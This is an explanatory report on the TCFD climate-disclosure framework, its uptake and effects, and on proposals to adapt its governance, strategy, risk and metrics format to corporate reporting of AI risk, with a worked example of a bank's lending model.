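# The TCFD climate-disclosure framework as a model for corporate AI risk reporting

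## What the TCFD asked companies to report

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) was a committee of executives, investors and accountants that worked from 2015 to 2023 on what companies should tell investors and lenders about their exposure to climate change. It was created by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the global financial system and reports to the G20 group of large economies. In June 2017 the Task Force published voluntary recommendations, which are now also called "TCFD". The UK later wrote them into law, and the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes investor-focused reporting standards for countries to adopt, based its climate standard, IFRS S2, on them. Several groups now want companies to report the risks of artificial intelligence in a similar way.

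### Why a financial-stability body took up climate

According to the TCFD's own history, the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors asked the FSB in April 2015 to review how the financial sector could take account of climate change. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the FSB, discussed the problem that September in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* (2015), a speech at the insurance market Lloyd's of London. Central banks look about two years ahead when they set interest rates and about ten when they oversee financial stability, but the worst effects of climate change lie beyond both planning horizons. Carney warned that once climate change became a defining problem for financial stability, it might already be too late.

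Mark Carney described three ways climate change could affect the financial system. Physical risk is the damage that floods, storms and other weather events do to property and trade, which causes losses for insurers and asset owners. Liability risk is the chance that people who have suffered losses will seek compensation from the companies they hold responsible. Transition risk comes from the move to a lower-carbon economy, since a new law or a cheaper technology can reduce the value of a coal mine. The TCFD later counted legal claims as a kind of transition risk, so its framework has only two categories, physical and transition.

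Carney's argument that markets were mispricing the risk rests mainly on the transition to a lower-carbon economy. He cited an estimate by the UN's climate science panel of how much carbon the world could still emit while probably keeping warming to 2°C. That was between a fifth and a third of the carbon in the world's proven reserves of oil, gas and coal. If the estimate was even roughly right, companies could not burn most of those reserves without expensive carbon capture, and an investor who valued an oil company as though it would sell all its reserves was paying too much. Carney had no objection to investors correcting such prices, but he worried that they would do it all at once, causing heavy losses and a lasting squeeze on credit.

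Carney favored disclosure partly because he had ruled out other tools. He thought that elected governments should choose climate policy, and that it was a mistake to steer money by adjusting capital rules, which exist to keep banks and insurers solvent. But companies could publish the information investors needed to form a view, and prices could then adjust gradually as opinions changed. Carney called disclosure a first step and wanted governments to add guidance on future carbon prices. He said better information would bring the adjustment forward only if governments' policies were credible.

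Carney counted nearly 400 existing climate-disclosure schemes, and over 90% of FTSE 100 companies took part in at least one, but the results were too fragmented for investors to compare companies. He proposed that an industry-led group design a single voluntary standard, modeled on one that had improved the largest banks' disclosures to investors after the financial crisis.

The FSB set up the TCFD that December, chaired by Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial-data company Bloomberg L.P. It began with 29 members and had 32 by 2017. Some were preparers, the accounting term for companies that write disclosures, and others were users, who read them to decide where to invest, lend or insure. The last membership list, in the TCFD's *2023 Status Report*, includes the finance chief of Unilever; executives from Tata Steel, the mining company BHP and the oil company Eni; fund managers from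 BlackRock and Aviva Investors; and representatives of two credit-rating agencies and the big accounting firms.

The TCFD's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) were voluntary. More than 100 firms declared their support at the launch, and by 2023 there were more than 4,800 supporters. That count includes governments and civil-society groups, so it measures endorsement rather than reporting.

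### Four parts and 11 disclosures

The Task Force divided its recommendations into four parts, meant to match how companies operate: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. These parts contain 11 specific disclosures.

On governance, the TCFD asked companies to describe how the board oversees climate-related risks and opportunities, and what role management plays in assessing and managing them. A reader learns from this who is responsible, but not how large the risks are.

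The TCFD asked companies for three disclosures on strategy, each harder to make than the last. First, a company describes the climate-related risks and opportunities it has identified over the short, medium and long term. The TCFD did not define "long term" in years, but told companies to choose a period based on the life of their assets and the risks they face. Physical risks may be acute, like a hurricane, or chronic, like a rising sea level; transition risks come from policy and law, technology, markets and reputation. Second, the company describes how these risks and opportunities affect its businesses, strategy and financial planning. Third, it describes how resilient its strategy would be under different climate scenarios, including one that holds warming to 2°C or less.

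Risk management also has three recommended disclosures. The company describes its processes for identifying and assessing climate-related risks, its processes for managing them, and how both fit into its overall risk management. The third disclosure lets a reader judge whether the people who handle the company's other risks also handle climate risk.

Under metrics and targets, the company discloses the metrics it uses to assess climate-related risks and opportunities, its greenhouse gas emissions, and its targets and performance against them. The TCFD used three standard carbon-accounting categories for emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as a power station's chimney. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or steam the company buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions along the value chain, from suppliers' factories to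 customers' use of the product. Scope 3 makes up most of an oil company's total because its customers burn the oil.

The TCFD's guidance for preparers, *Implementing the Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2021), also asked companies to put the disclosures in their annual financial filings, which contain their audited accounts. The chief financial officer, audit committee and board would then review them as they did other financial information. A company that left something out was to explain why. Regulators call this rule "comply or explain", though here no regulator enforced it.

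### Which information counts as material

In accounting, materiality is the test of what a company must report. Under financial materiality, a company must report information that could reasonably influence the decisions of investors and lenders. Under impact materiality, it must report its significant effects on people, society or the environment, whether or not they affect its profits.

The TCFD used the financial test, which can leave out harms that an impact test would include. In an example from its guidance, a company with high emissions may conclude that the financial impact is minimal over its planning horizon if its government is unlikely to impose binding limits. The financial test then lets the company leave those emissions out of its report, even though they still warm the planet.

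The Task Force limited this effect in two ways. It asked every company to describe its governance and risk management, and applied the materiality test only to strategy and to metrics and targets. In 2021 it also asked companies to report Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions regardless of materiality, although a few of its members wanted to keep the test for them. Scope 3 emissions stayed subject to the test. There was good reason to worry that companies would use the test to avoid disclosing. *Defining material climate risks*, from the Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB), a group that developed environmental reporting standards, examined how FTSE 350 companies had responded to an earlier British law on emissions reporting. Of those that did not disclose, 44% gave materiality as the main reason. The ISSB has nonetheless kept to financial materiality alone, according to the pensions magazine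 IPE.

### Scenario analysis

Scenario analysis means working out how a company's strategy and finances would fare under several possible futures. Royal Dutch Shell had planned this way since the early 1970s, but few companies had applied the method to climate when the TCFD took it up in *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017). A scenario is a hypothetical path to a particular outcome, and it need not be the most likely one. The company picks a few plausible and clearly distinct scenarios, estimates how each would affect its costs, revenues and assets, and considers what it would change in response.

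Take an imaginary electricity utility whose power stations emit 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In one scenario the government introduces a carbon price of $50 a tonne. If the utility carries on as before, it faces a cost of

10 million tonnes × $50 per tonne = $500 million a year.

A utility that emits 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would pay nothing without a carbon price, $500 million at $50 a tonne, and $1 billion at $100 a tonne. An investor can compare these costs with the utility's profits. A company that earns $2 billion a year could absorb the $500 million, but one that earns $300 million would have to raise its prices or shut its dirtiest plants.

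The sum is only a starting point, and it is sensitive to assumptions. For example, the TCFD asked companies whether a carbon price would apply to all emissions or only at the margin. If the government charged this utility only for emissions above an allowance of 8 million tonnes, the bill would fall to $100 million. The TCFD asked companies to publish such assumptions, but conceded that companies would still be hard to compare directly because each could choose its own.

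The calculation works because engineers measure or estimate emissions in tonnes and governments set carbon prices per tonne. Climate scientists convert other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalents, counting a tonne of methane as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. The shared unit also allows an investor to compare two utilities or add up the emissions of a whole portfolio. If the utility reported only that its emissions were "significant", or that it had had 14 pollution incidents that year, an investor could not use a price of $50 a tonne to calculate its carbon costs. Physical risk is harder to calculate for a similar reason. A company has to estimate flood damage or lost production site by site, and in 2017 most companies could not easily use the output of climate models.

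### How many companies did it

The Task Force published six status reports on how far companies had followed its recommendations. For the last, in October 2023, it used a language model to search more than 19,000 documents from 1,365 large companies in eight industries, covering fiscal years 2020 to 2022. It found that 58% of the companies made at least five of the 11 recommended disclosures in fiscal 2022, up from 18% in fiscal 2020. Only 4% made all 11 in fiscal 2022. The average number of disclosures per company rose from 3.2 to 5.3 over the two years.

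| Part | Disclosure | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Board oversight | 39% | 64% |
| Governance | Management's role | 23% | 44% |
| Strategy | Risks and opportunities | 36% | 62% |
| Strategy | Impact on the company | 26% | 43% |
| Strategy | Resilience under scenarios | 4% | 11% |
| Risk management | Identifying and assessing risks | 14% | 36% |
| Risk management | Managing risks | 19% | 39% |
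| Risk management | Integration into overall risk management | 11% | 25% |
| Metrics and targets | Climate-related metrics | 58% | 71% |
| Metrics and targets | Greenhouse gas emissions | 50% | 66% |
| Metrics and targets | Targets | 42% | 66% |

Few companies reported on resilience, although this disclosure comes closest to Carney's original worry. Companies were six times as likely to publish their emissions as to explain how their strategy would hold up under different climate scenarios. Difficulty is probably part of the reason. In an earlier survey of over 200 companies, nearly 90% rated the resilience disclosure somewhat or very difficult. It was most common in Europe, at 24%, compared with 6% in North America.

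Disclosure also varied by industry and company size. Energy companies averaged 6.3 disclosures. Technology and media companies averaged 3.7, the lowest of the eight industries, and the Task Force thought this might be because they were less exposed to climate risk. Companies worth over $12.3 billion averaged 6.7, and those worth less than $3.2 billion averaged 3.9. Although the Task Force had asked companies to use their financial filings, the disclosures were four times more likely to appear in sustainability and annual reports than in financial filings.

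These figures measure whether a company said something on a topic. The Task Force did not design the review to judge quality, so a vague paragraph could count as much as a detailed one. The software also made no allowance for companies that left out information because it was immaterial, so the count could be too harsh. It read only English, and it differed from the software used for the previous two reports, so the TCFD warned against comparing the results.

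The ISSB issued its first standards in June 2023, and the FSB regarded them as the culmination of the Task Force's work. The TCFD released its last status report on 12 October 2023 and disbanded the same day. In the report's opening letter, Bloomberg called the Task Force's work "an unequivocal success", but also wrote that reporting on climate change's impact on companies' businesses was lagging behind.

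At the FSB's request, the IFRS Foundation, the ISSB's parent body, took over the monitoring. Its first findings, published in *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024), cover 3,814 public companies in fiscal 2023. Of these, 82% made at least one of the 11 disclosures, and fewer than 3% made them all. The trade publication Sustainable Investor reported that 44% made at least five. That is well below the TCFD's 58%, but the drop probably reflects which companies were in the sample. The new sample was almost three times as large, and the TCFD had also found lower rates when it extended its own review to some 3,100 companies of all sizes. The FSB (2024) took the new figures to show that the number of companies making such disclosures was still growing.

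## How the format has been adapted to AI risk

In August 2023, two months after the ISSB issued its first standards, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published *AI-Related Risk* (Witzel and Bhargava, 2023), which proposed extending those standards to AI and made eight recommendations to the ISSB. Witzel and Bhargava also worked with NuEnergy.ai, which sells AI governance software and training, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome.

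### An AI layer for the ISSB's standards

Witzel and Bhargava started from the draft of IFRS S1, the ISSB's general standard for sustainability risks, which has the same four parts as the TCFD. They also kept its focus on financial materiality. As evidence that AI matters to investors, they cited the fall in Google's shares in February 2023, when the company lost 9% of its value, about $100 billion, in one day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error. This is weak evidence for a reporting standard, because investors learned of the error from the news.

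The first three recommendations, which set the scope, are that the ISSB should cover AI, combine general questions with industry-specific ones, and consult on a definition of AI. The next three address a problem the TCFD did not have to the same degree, because "a company that uses AI" may soon describe almost every large company. Witzel and Bhargava wanted each company to begin with a "statement of context" saying whether it develops AI, buys it or hosts it on a platform, and whether it does so for its own use or for others. Its answer would affect what else it had to report. A light user could cover AI in its general sustainability report, while a company that develops AI intensively or uses it for high-impact decisions would make separate disclosures. They left the ISSB to decide where to draw the line.

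The last two recommendations are that the ISSB adapt the disclosure questions in IFRS S1 to AI and review the SASB standards, which list disclosure topics and metrics for 77 industries. The SASB standard for software companies, for example, covers data privacy and security, but Witzel and Bhargava found nothing in it on whether an AI system is accurate, fair or explainable.

### Ten disclosures in place of 11

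Three years later the ISSB still had no standard on AI. In July 2026 the non-profit Partnership on AI published *AI Disclosure Recommendations*, a draft for testing that contains ten disclosures under the TCFD's four headings. The draft imposes no new requirements because, according to the Partnership's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, companies already have reporting standards but lack guidance on applying them to AI. IFRS S1, for example, covers any sustainability-related risk that could reasonably affect a company's cash flows or cost of capital, so a company can already report AI under it. The draft works with either financial or impact materiality, depending on which standard the company follows.

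| Part | TCFD | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Board oversight | Board oversight |
| Governance | Management's role | Management's role |
| Strategy | Risks and opportunities | Risks and opportunities, with their effects on the company |
| Strategy | Impact on the company | Merged with risks and opportunities |
| Strategy | Resilience under scenarios | None |
| Strategy | None | Impacts on people, society and the environment |
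| Strategy | None | Stakeholders' views |
| Risk management | Identifying and assessing risks | Identifying, assessing and prioritizing, with integration into overall risk management |
| Risk management | Managing risks | Policies, actions and resources for managing |
| Risk management | Integration into overall risk management | Merged with identifying and assessing |
| Metrics and targets | Climate-related metrics | AI-related metrics |
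| Metrics and targets | Greenhouse gas emissions | None |
| Metrics and targets | Targets | Goals and targets |
| Metrics and targets | None | How the company tracks whether its approach works |

Partnership on AI keeps nine of the TCFD's disclosures, merged into seven. It leaves out greenhouse gas emissions, although it includes energy use among the environmental impacts a company might describe. Resilience is also missing: companies are asked for effects over the short, medium and long term, and "unknown risks" are mentioned, but companies don't have to work out how their strategy would fare in different futures. Witzel and Bhargava kept a question about a company's capacity to adjust to AI-related uncertainty, but did not mention scenarios. IFRS S1 has a resilience requirement similar to the TCFD's, so a company that reports under it cannot ignore the subject, but the Partnership gives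 no help in applying the idea of resilience to AI.

The Partnership's omission of scenario analysis is understandable, since few companies disclosed it even for climate. But AI seems a good subject for it because AI's effects on business are so hard to predict. A software company could describe how its revenue would change if AI agents replaced half its customers' staff, or if courts held it liable for its agents' mistakes. An investor would probably learn more from that than from another account of the board's committees.

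The disclosures on impacts and stakeholders go beyond the TCFD's purpose. In the first, a company describes effects on workers, human rights and the environment, with special attention to vulnerable groups. In the second, it reports whom it consulted, what they said and whether this changed its strategy. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a review by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for Partnership on AI, covers reports available in July 2025 from 50 large and mostly well-known companies, half of them in technology. Only 10% of the companies reported any concerns or views that stakeholders had raised about AI.

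### What a bank would report

Suppose a listed bank buys an AI model from a developer and uses it to decide who gets a personal loan. Its statement of context would say that it buys AI for its own use. Because a wrong decision can do an applicant real harm, the bank would probably have to make the fuller set of disclosures that Witzel and Bhargava proposed for high-impact uses. The rest of its report could follow the Partnership on AI draft.

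Under governance, the bank would name the board committee responsible for AI and describe its members' expertise. It would say whether the board approves audits of the lending model, which executive is accountable for the model's results, and whether that executive's pay depends on them.

In the strategy part, the bank would first describe what it gains from the model, perhaps faster decisions and lower staff costs, and state what share of its revenue depends on the model. It would then describe its dependence on the developer and state who pays, under their contract, if the model discriminates illegally. The bank would also describe the effects on applicants, including those it refuses, and report what consumer groups had told it.

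Under risk management, the bank would explain how it tested the model before using it, how it checks whether accuracy declines as the economy changes, and what kinds of failure it would report to the board. It would also say how a refused applicant can appeal and whether the staff who manage its other credit risks oversee the model.

The metrics might include the gap between predicted and actual defaults, approval rates for different groups of applicants, the number of successful appeals and the hours the system was out of service. The bank would set targets for some of these.

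The climate framework's governance disclosures need hardly any changes for AI, because a board can oversee AI through the same committees and reports it uses for other risks. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that 58% of the companies they reviewed already disclosed that the board or one of its committees discussed AI. They counted any relevant statement, however vague.

Strategy and risk management are harder for the bank to report on if it bought the model. Witzel and Bhargava suggested asking developers what training data they had chosen and why, but the bank can answer only if the developer tells it. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that 20% of companies, and 12% of those outside technology, disclosed risks or opportunities from their vendors' use of AI. Companies have a similar difficulty reporting their suppliers' emissions, but they can use industry averages when they lack suppliers'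 data. Investors would learn little from an average for lending models about whether the bank's own model is biased.

### The missing unit

The format stalls at metrics. The bank can convert some of its AI risk into money, much as the utility did with its carbon emissions. Suppose it lends $2 billion a year through the model, the model underestimates the share of loans that will default by one percentage point, and the bank loses 60% of the value of each bad loan. The mistake then costs it

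$2 billion × 1% × 60% = $12 million on each year's lending.

But the utility can estimate its emissions before any government taxes them, while the bank may discover the one-point error only after borrowers stop paying. The sum also covers only one kind of failure. A gap in approval rates between two groups is measured in percentage points, an outage in hours and a data leak in the number of customers affected, and there is no agreed way to add these up. An investor also cannot compare the bank's error rate with that of a hospital's diagnostic system, or total the errors across a portfolio, because the harm from an AI error depends on what the system is used for.

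Some proposals borrow only the form of carbon accounting. Witzel and Bhargava describe an earlier scheme by the political scientist Henrik Skaug Sætra that sorts AI's effects into three "scopes" by where in the supply chain they occur. This helps a company locate the effects but not measure them. Partnership on AI acknowledges that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many of the risks do not suit numerical measurement. It advises companies to use their judgment and explain their numbers. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that companies' disclosures about AI's risks and effects for people and society were almost entirely narrative rather than numerical.

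### Nature reporting had the same problem

The Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) had already applied the TCFD's format to nature, which has no single unit of measurement. Its members, executives from companies, banks and investment firms, began work in 2021 and published their recommendations in September 2023. They kept all 11 TCFD disclosures, reworded for nature, and added three: how the company engages with indigenous peoples and other affected communities, where its operations are, and how it assesses its value chain.

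In place of tonnes of carbon, the TNFD chose a short list of core metrics, including the area of land whose use a company has changed and the volume of water it takes from places where water is scarce. Companies report these on a "comply or explain" basis. Disclosing locations makes the numbers easier to interpret, because a cubic metre of water matters more in a desert than in a rainforest. AI reporting could copy this fairly directly, with a handful of metrics for each use, such as lending or hiring, and a statement of where the company uses AI for that purpose. Witzel and Bhargava made a similar suggestion when they asked for separate metrics for the whole company and for individual uses.

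Companies have adopted the TNFD's nature-reporting format without waiting for a common unit of measurement. By September 2026, more than 1,000 organizations in 56 countries and regions had published disclosures in line with it, according to Sustainability Online's *TNFD reporting doubles to more than 1,000 organisations* (2026). It is less clear whether investors can use these disclosures. In South Korea, only about one in ten companies in the main share index report on nature, and most of those give little measurable information, according to Eco-Business' *Only one in 10 South Korean listed firms discloses nature-related risks*. Nature Positive's *Landmark State of Nature Indicators and Metrics launched* (2026) announced a new common set of indicators in October, three years after the TNFD finished its recommendations.

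In November 2025 the ISSB said it would draw on the TNFD's framework, and the TNFD agreed to finish its current technical work and then pause (IFRS Foundation, 2025). Accounting Today's *ISSB to take over work of TNFD on nature-related financial disclosures* likened this to the ISSB's earlier takeover of the TCFD's work. Unlike the TCFD's recommendations, however, the TNFD's will not become a standard, at least for now. In April 2026 the ISSB decided against either a nature standard or changes to its existing ones, according to Linklaters' *ISSB to develop practice statement on nature disclosures* (2026). It chose a "practice statement", which explains how to report on nature under IFRS S1. A company can comply with the ISSB's standards without using the statement, although IFRS Foundation's *The proposed way forward for nature* notes that a country may make it compulsory and that a full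 standard remains possible. In June the ISSB decided that companies may use TNFD metrics where these support IFRS S1 and do not conflict with its standards, according to a summary by the Jamaica Stock Exchange. The ISSB has since published its proposals, and ICAEW is collecting its members' views until 18 December (*Two weeks to feedback on ISSB plans to improve nature disclosures*, 2026).

So companies can use the format without a common unit, but investors may be unable to compare the reports. The ISSB chose weaker guidance for a different reason. According to IFRS Foundation (2026), companies and countries are still adopting the first two standards, and the ISSB did not want to disrupt them. That reason would apply to AI too, so Partnership on AI's decision to offer guidance looks realistic.

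### Reporting failures when they happen

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the Social Science Research Council in New York, uses a different model, the US rule on cybersecurity. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to describe in their annual report (Form 10-K) how they manage cyber risk. Companies must also tell investors about a serious cyberattack, on Form 8-K, within four business days of concluding that it is material. The paper proposes the same two requirements for AI.

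The annual section that Strauss and colleagues proposed would look familiar to TCFD users. A company would explain where AI fits in its business, who is accountable for it, and how it tests its systems and responds to failures. It would also list what it depends on, such as an outside model or a single cloud provider. Strauss and colleagues wanted companies to label the main items with machine-readable tags so that analysts could compare them, but they did not ask for a general set of metrics and targets.

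The new 8-K item departs further from the TCFD. A company would file when AI meaningfully affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances, and a change of model alone would not require a filing. Strauss and colleagues' examples include two that could happen to the bank, a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of access to an outside model that a product depends on.

If the bank's model starts to misprice loans in March, an annual report may not mention it until the following February. Even then, the bank might write only that its models "may contain errors", which it could have written the year before. With an 8-K, investors would learn the date and nature of the particular failure within days of the bank concluding that it was material. Over several years, analysts could use such filings to estimate how often lending models fail and how much the failures cost. This would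 partly make up for the missing unit, since insurers have long priced fire and car insurance from records of past losses.

Event reporting also has gaps. The $12 million loss might be too small to matter to a large bank's investors, and so might a few hundred unfair refusals, however much they matter to the applicants. Near misses and risks that have not yet caused a failure would not appear. Investors still need the annual section for those, and preferably the scenario analysis that both Partnership on AI and Strauss and colleagues left out.

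Strauss and colleagues argue that companies do not volunteer bad news. As evidence, they collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Most concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and financial results. Strauss and colleagues used a language model to rate the tone of the filings that contained enough text, and two-thirds of these were rated positive. This fits their argument, but it does not show how many serious incidents companies did not disclose, because nobody has a list of those. They also wrote that the cyber rule "seems to have worked", but gave no before-and-after figures.

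A larger gap is that SEC reporting applies mainly to public companies. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were private and did not have to file either form. A 2012 law had raised the threshold for mandatory reporting from 500 shareholders to 2,000, although companies with 500 or more non-wealthy investors must still report. The law also excluded employees who received shares as pay from the count, and investors who pool their money in a single vehicle count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues wanted to close these loopholes and cap private fundraising, for example at $1 billion. Stock market listings would solve the problem for individual developers, and Partnership on AI mentions those of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. But if the bank's developer stays private, the bank's investors may have only the bank's own filings to rely on.

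### Insurers, auditors and buyers

Groups other than investors could also use the information. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standardized disclosure would help insurers set premiums, auditors check companies' claims and buyers write safety requirements into contracts. Each can pressure a company in ways that a reader of its annual report cannot. Insurers have put such pressure on owners of commercial property, some of whom replaced their roofs to get better rates.

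Tomei and colleagues express the value of an AI project to an investor as

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X),

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, or how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. They then let λ depend on I, the gap between what the company knows and what the investor knows:

λ(I) = λ₀ × e^(sI).

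Here λ₀ is the investor's attitude to risk with full information, and s determines whether missing information makes the investor more or less cautious. If the bank's lending project has an expected return of $30 million and a standard deviation of $20 million, and λ₀ is 0.5, the project is worth 30 − 0.5 × 20 = $20 million to an investor with full information. With an information gap of 1, it is worth about $13.5 million if s is 0.5 and about $23.9 million if s is −0.5.

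Better disclosure could therefore either raise or lower investment in AI, depending on whether investors are now too fearful or too enthusiastic. Tomei and colleagues did not estimate s from data, so the model is an illustration. They also note that E(X) is the investor's private return, which leaves out harm to others unless the company has to pay for it. Insurance and liability law can make the company pay for some harms. But an applicant who never learns why the bank refused a loan will probably not sue, so neither the insurer nor the investor would have a cost to consider.

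Tomei and colleagues list several things developers could report in a standard form, including where their training data came from, the results of adversarial tests, and how much they spend each quarter on computing for safety work. Spending is easier to compare because it has a common unit, but a developer can spend a lot on safety and still sell a biased model. Tomei and colleagues want common standards partly because inconsistent metrics in sustainability reporting encouraged greenwashing, and they fear "safety washing" in AI. They also think disclosure duties should depend on a company's size, since the cost could wipe out a startup's profits.

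Much of what they list describes a model, whereas the TCFD's format describes a company. The bank needs both kinds of information when it chooses a supplier. Partnership on AI considers stock market filings of limited use to business customers, who rely more on model cards, in which developers describe a model's performance and limits. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that companies' formal reports sometimes mention these cards but do not include the cards' findings.

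## What disclosure has changed so far

Supporters of disclosure expect that when a company reports a risk, investors will reprice its shares or press its managers, and the company will then change what it does. The best evidence that climate disclosure changes what companies do comes from a British rule, older than the TCFD, that made them publish their emissions. Research on AI disclosure has mostly counted what companies report, so little is known about how investors and companies respond.

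### What TCFD supporters reported

The TCFD's own reviews recorded whether a company made each disclosure. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus and Leippold instead measured what share of companies' annual reports dealt with each of the TCFD's four parts. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to sort passages into these parts, using more than 17,000 hand-labeled sentences about climate risk. They then ran it on annual reports from 2015 to 2020 by 818 companies that supported the TCFD.

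The total share rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between the 2017 launch and 2020. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management, which a company can describe without revealing how much it could lose. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote very little about strategy or about metrics and targets. Bingler and colleagues concluded that support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk, and that companies cherry-picked the categories with the least material information.

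This is better evidence of selective reporting than of how much reporting grew. A topic's share of the text can stay flat while reports get longer, and one table of emissions may be more useful to an investor than ten pages about committees. *Evaluating TCFD Reporting* (Auzepy, Lenz and colleagues, 2022) used a different language model on 3,335 reports from 188 banks that supported the TCFD, and found that reporting on strategy and metrics had grown especially fast. But within those areas, the banks disclosed less about the harder topics, such as their lending to fossil-fuel companies and their use of climate scenarios.

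*Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14,584 annual reports by large listed companies. According to a summary in *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), voluntary disclosure was often associated with more cheap talk, while targeted climate engagement was associated with less. Companies with more cheap talk also had faster-growing emissions.

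Bingler, Kraus and Leippold thought compulsory reporting might solve the problem. France had required climate-risk reports from large financial institutions since 2016, and French reports covered strategy and metrics much more fully. Britain's experience is less encouraging. More than 1,300 large British businesses have had to report along TCFD lines since April 2023. *First Mandatory UK TCFD Disclosures Reveal Focus On Climate Preparedness* (Verdantix, 2023) found that these businesses had concentrated on governance and risk management and were reluctant to publish detailed, forward-looking information about resilience.

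### What investors did with the information

Share prices have reacted only slightly to climate-disclosure rules. *Stock market reaction to mandatory carbon disclosure announcements* reports that news of Britain's emissions-reporting rule had little effect on the market as a whole, although high-carbon companies with large institutional shareholders lost value. Janßen's master's thesis, *Climate risk disclosure regulations and their impact on financial markets*, examines eleven later UK announcements and also finds a small overall response, with carbon-intensive companies tending to lose more when the rules became stricter. Because both studies measure reactions to announcements, they mainly capture what investors expected the rules to do and cannot show what investors learned from the reports.

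Studies of the cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand, find somewhat larger effects. *From Mandate to Market across the Globe*, a working paper covering 62 countries, estimates that compulsory environmental, social and governance reporting lowered the cost of equity by half a percentage point. For a company with $10 billion of equity, that is $50 million a year. Researchers at Kyushu University found that cutting emissions and following the TCFD's guidelines could lower the cost of equity in industries where climate was a major concern, but not in industries like education, according to *Companies that mitigate climate change reduce their cost of capital, finds study* (2024). The results for debt are less promising. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) compared companies' statements about climate with their emissions and found no consistent relation to the kinds of debt they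 used.

Carney expected disclosure to separate companies, making capital more expensive for those with the most to lose from the transition. A lower average cost of equity for companies that report is also not quite that result, and may simply mean that investors dislike uncertainty and accept slightly lower returns to reduce it.

Nadia Ameli and co-authors argued in 2020 that transparency alone does not redirect capital, because investors who can see a risk do not necessarily act on it. A pension fund, for example, may know that a coal company is risky and still hold the shares because it tracks an index, or because its trustees judge managers on this year's returns.

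Defenders of disclosure can reply that Carney called it only a first step, and that investors who do want to act need information to act on. For example, CDP's *Putting a price on disclosure* describes how the Bank of England, in late 2021 and early 2022, adjusted the maximum price it would pay for a company's bonds according to four criteria: disclosure in line with the TCFD, emissions targets, emissions intensity and recent changes in emissions. But the Bank is a public institution that had already decided to favor companies with stronger climate performance. Disclosure helped it choose among companies, which doesn't refute Ameli's point about ordinary investors.

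### What happened when companies had to publish a number

From October 2013, the UK required its listed companies to publish their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports, along with the ratio of emissions to a measure of activity such as sales. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 companies subject to the rule with 104 listed companies in other western European countries between 2009 and 2018. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others', and their gross margins did not change significantly.

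Downar and colleagues took their figures from the EU's emissions trading system, in which outside verifiers check each plant's emissions. Emissions were measured the same way before and after the rule, so a change in measurement cannot explain the fall. They also left out power generation because the UK had introduced an extra carbon charge for it in 2013.

The result is surprising because each plant's emissions were already public, and more than two-thirds of the British companies also reported voluntarily to CDP, which collects companies' environmental data. The new rule made each company add up its emissions and print the total where shareholders would see it, which Downar and colleagues compare to a pillory. They also cite a study of US mining companies, whose safety records improved after a law made them include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, although this information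 was also already public.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Downar and colleagues studied only 24 British companies, and their 2020 working paper had estimated a cut of 14–18%. Their data cover direct emissions from European plants, so a company that moved production to Asia, or bought electricity it used to generate, would appear to have cut emissions more than it had. But Jouvenot and Krueger used different data in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* and also found that companies reduced emissions in response to the law.

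The British rule came two years before the FSB created the TCFD and four years before its recommendations, and it required figures in tonnes, so evidence from it supports compulsory measurement much more than the TCFD's largely narrative format. Evidence on the UK's later TCFD mandate is more limited. *Mandatory TCFD Disclosure and Corporate Financial Performance* (Gupta, 2025) found that the mandate raised the profitability of non-financial companies, especially large ones. This result concerns profits rather than emissions, and it is hard to attribute to the mandate, which took effect while companies were recovering from the pandemic and energy prices were rising sharply. Those conditions may have affected large and small companies differently.

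### Many mentions of AI risk, few details

For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to search 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports did so substantively. A substantive passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. For example, a statement that the company had set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a certain date would count, but a warning that AI regulation might affect compliance would not.

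The 4.3% figure may be slightly low because Jaworski and Sutton graded each report by its most common type of passage, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones did not count as substantive. But the quality of disclosure does not seem to be improving much. The number of reports that mention AI risk more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, while the share of those reports that were substantive stayed at around 10%.

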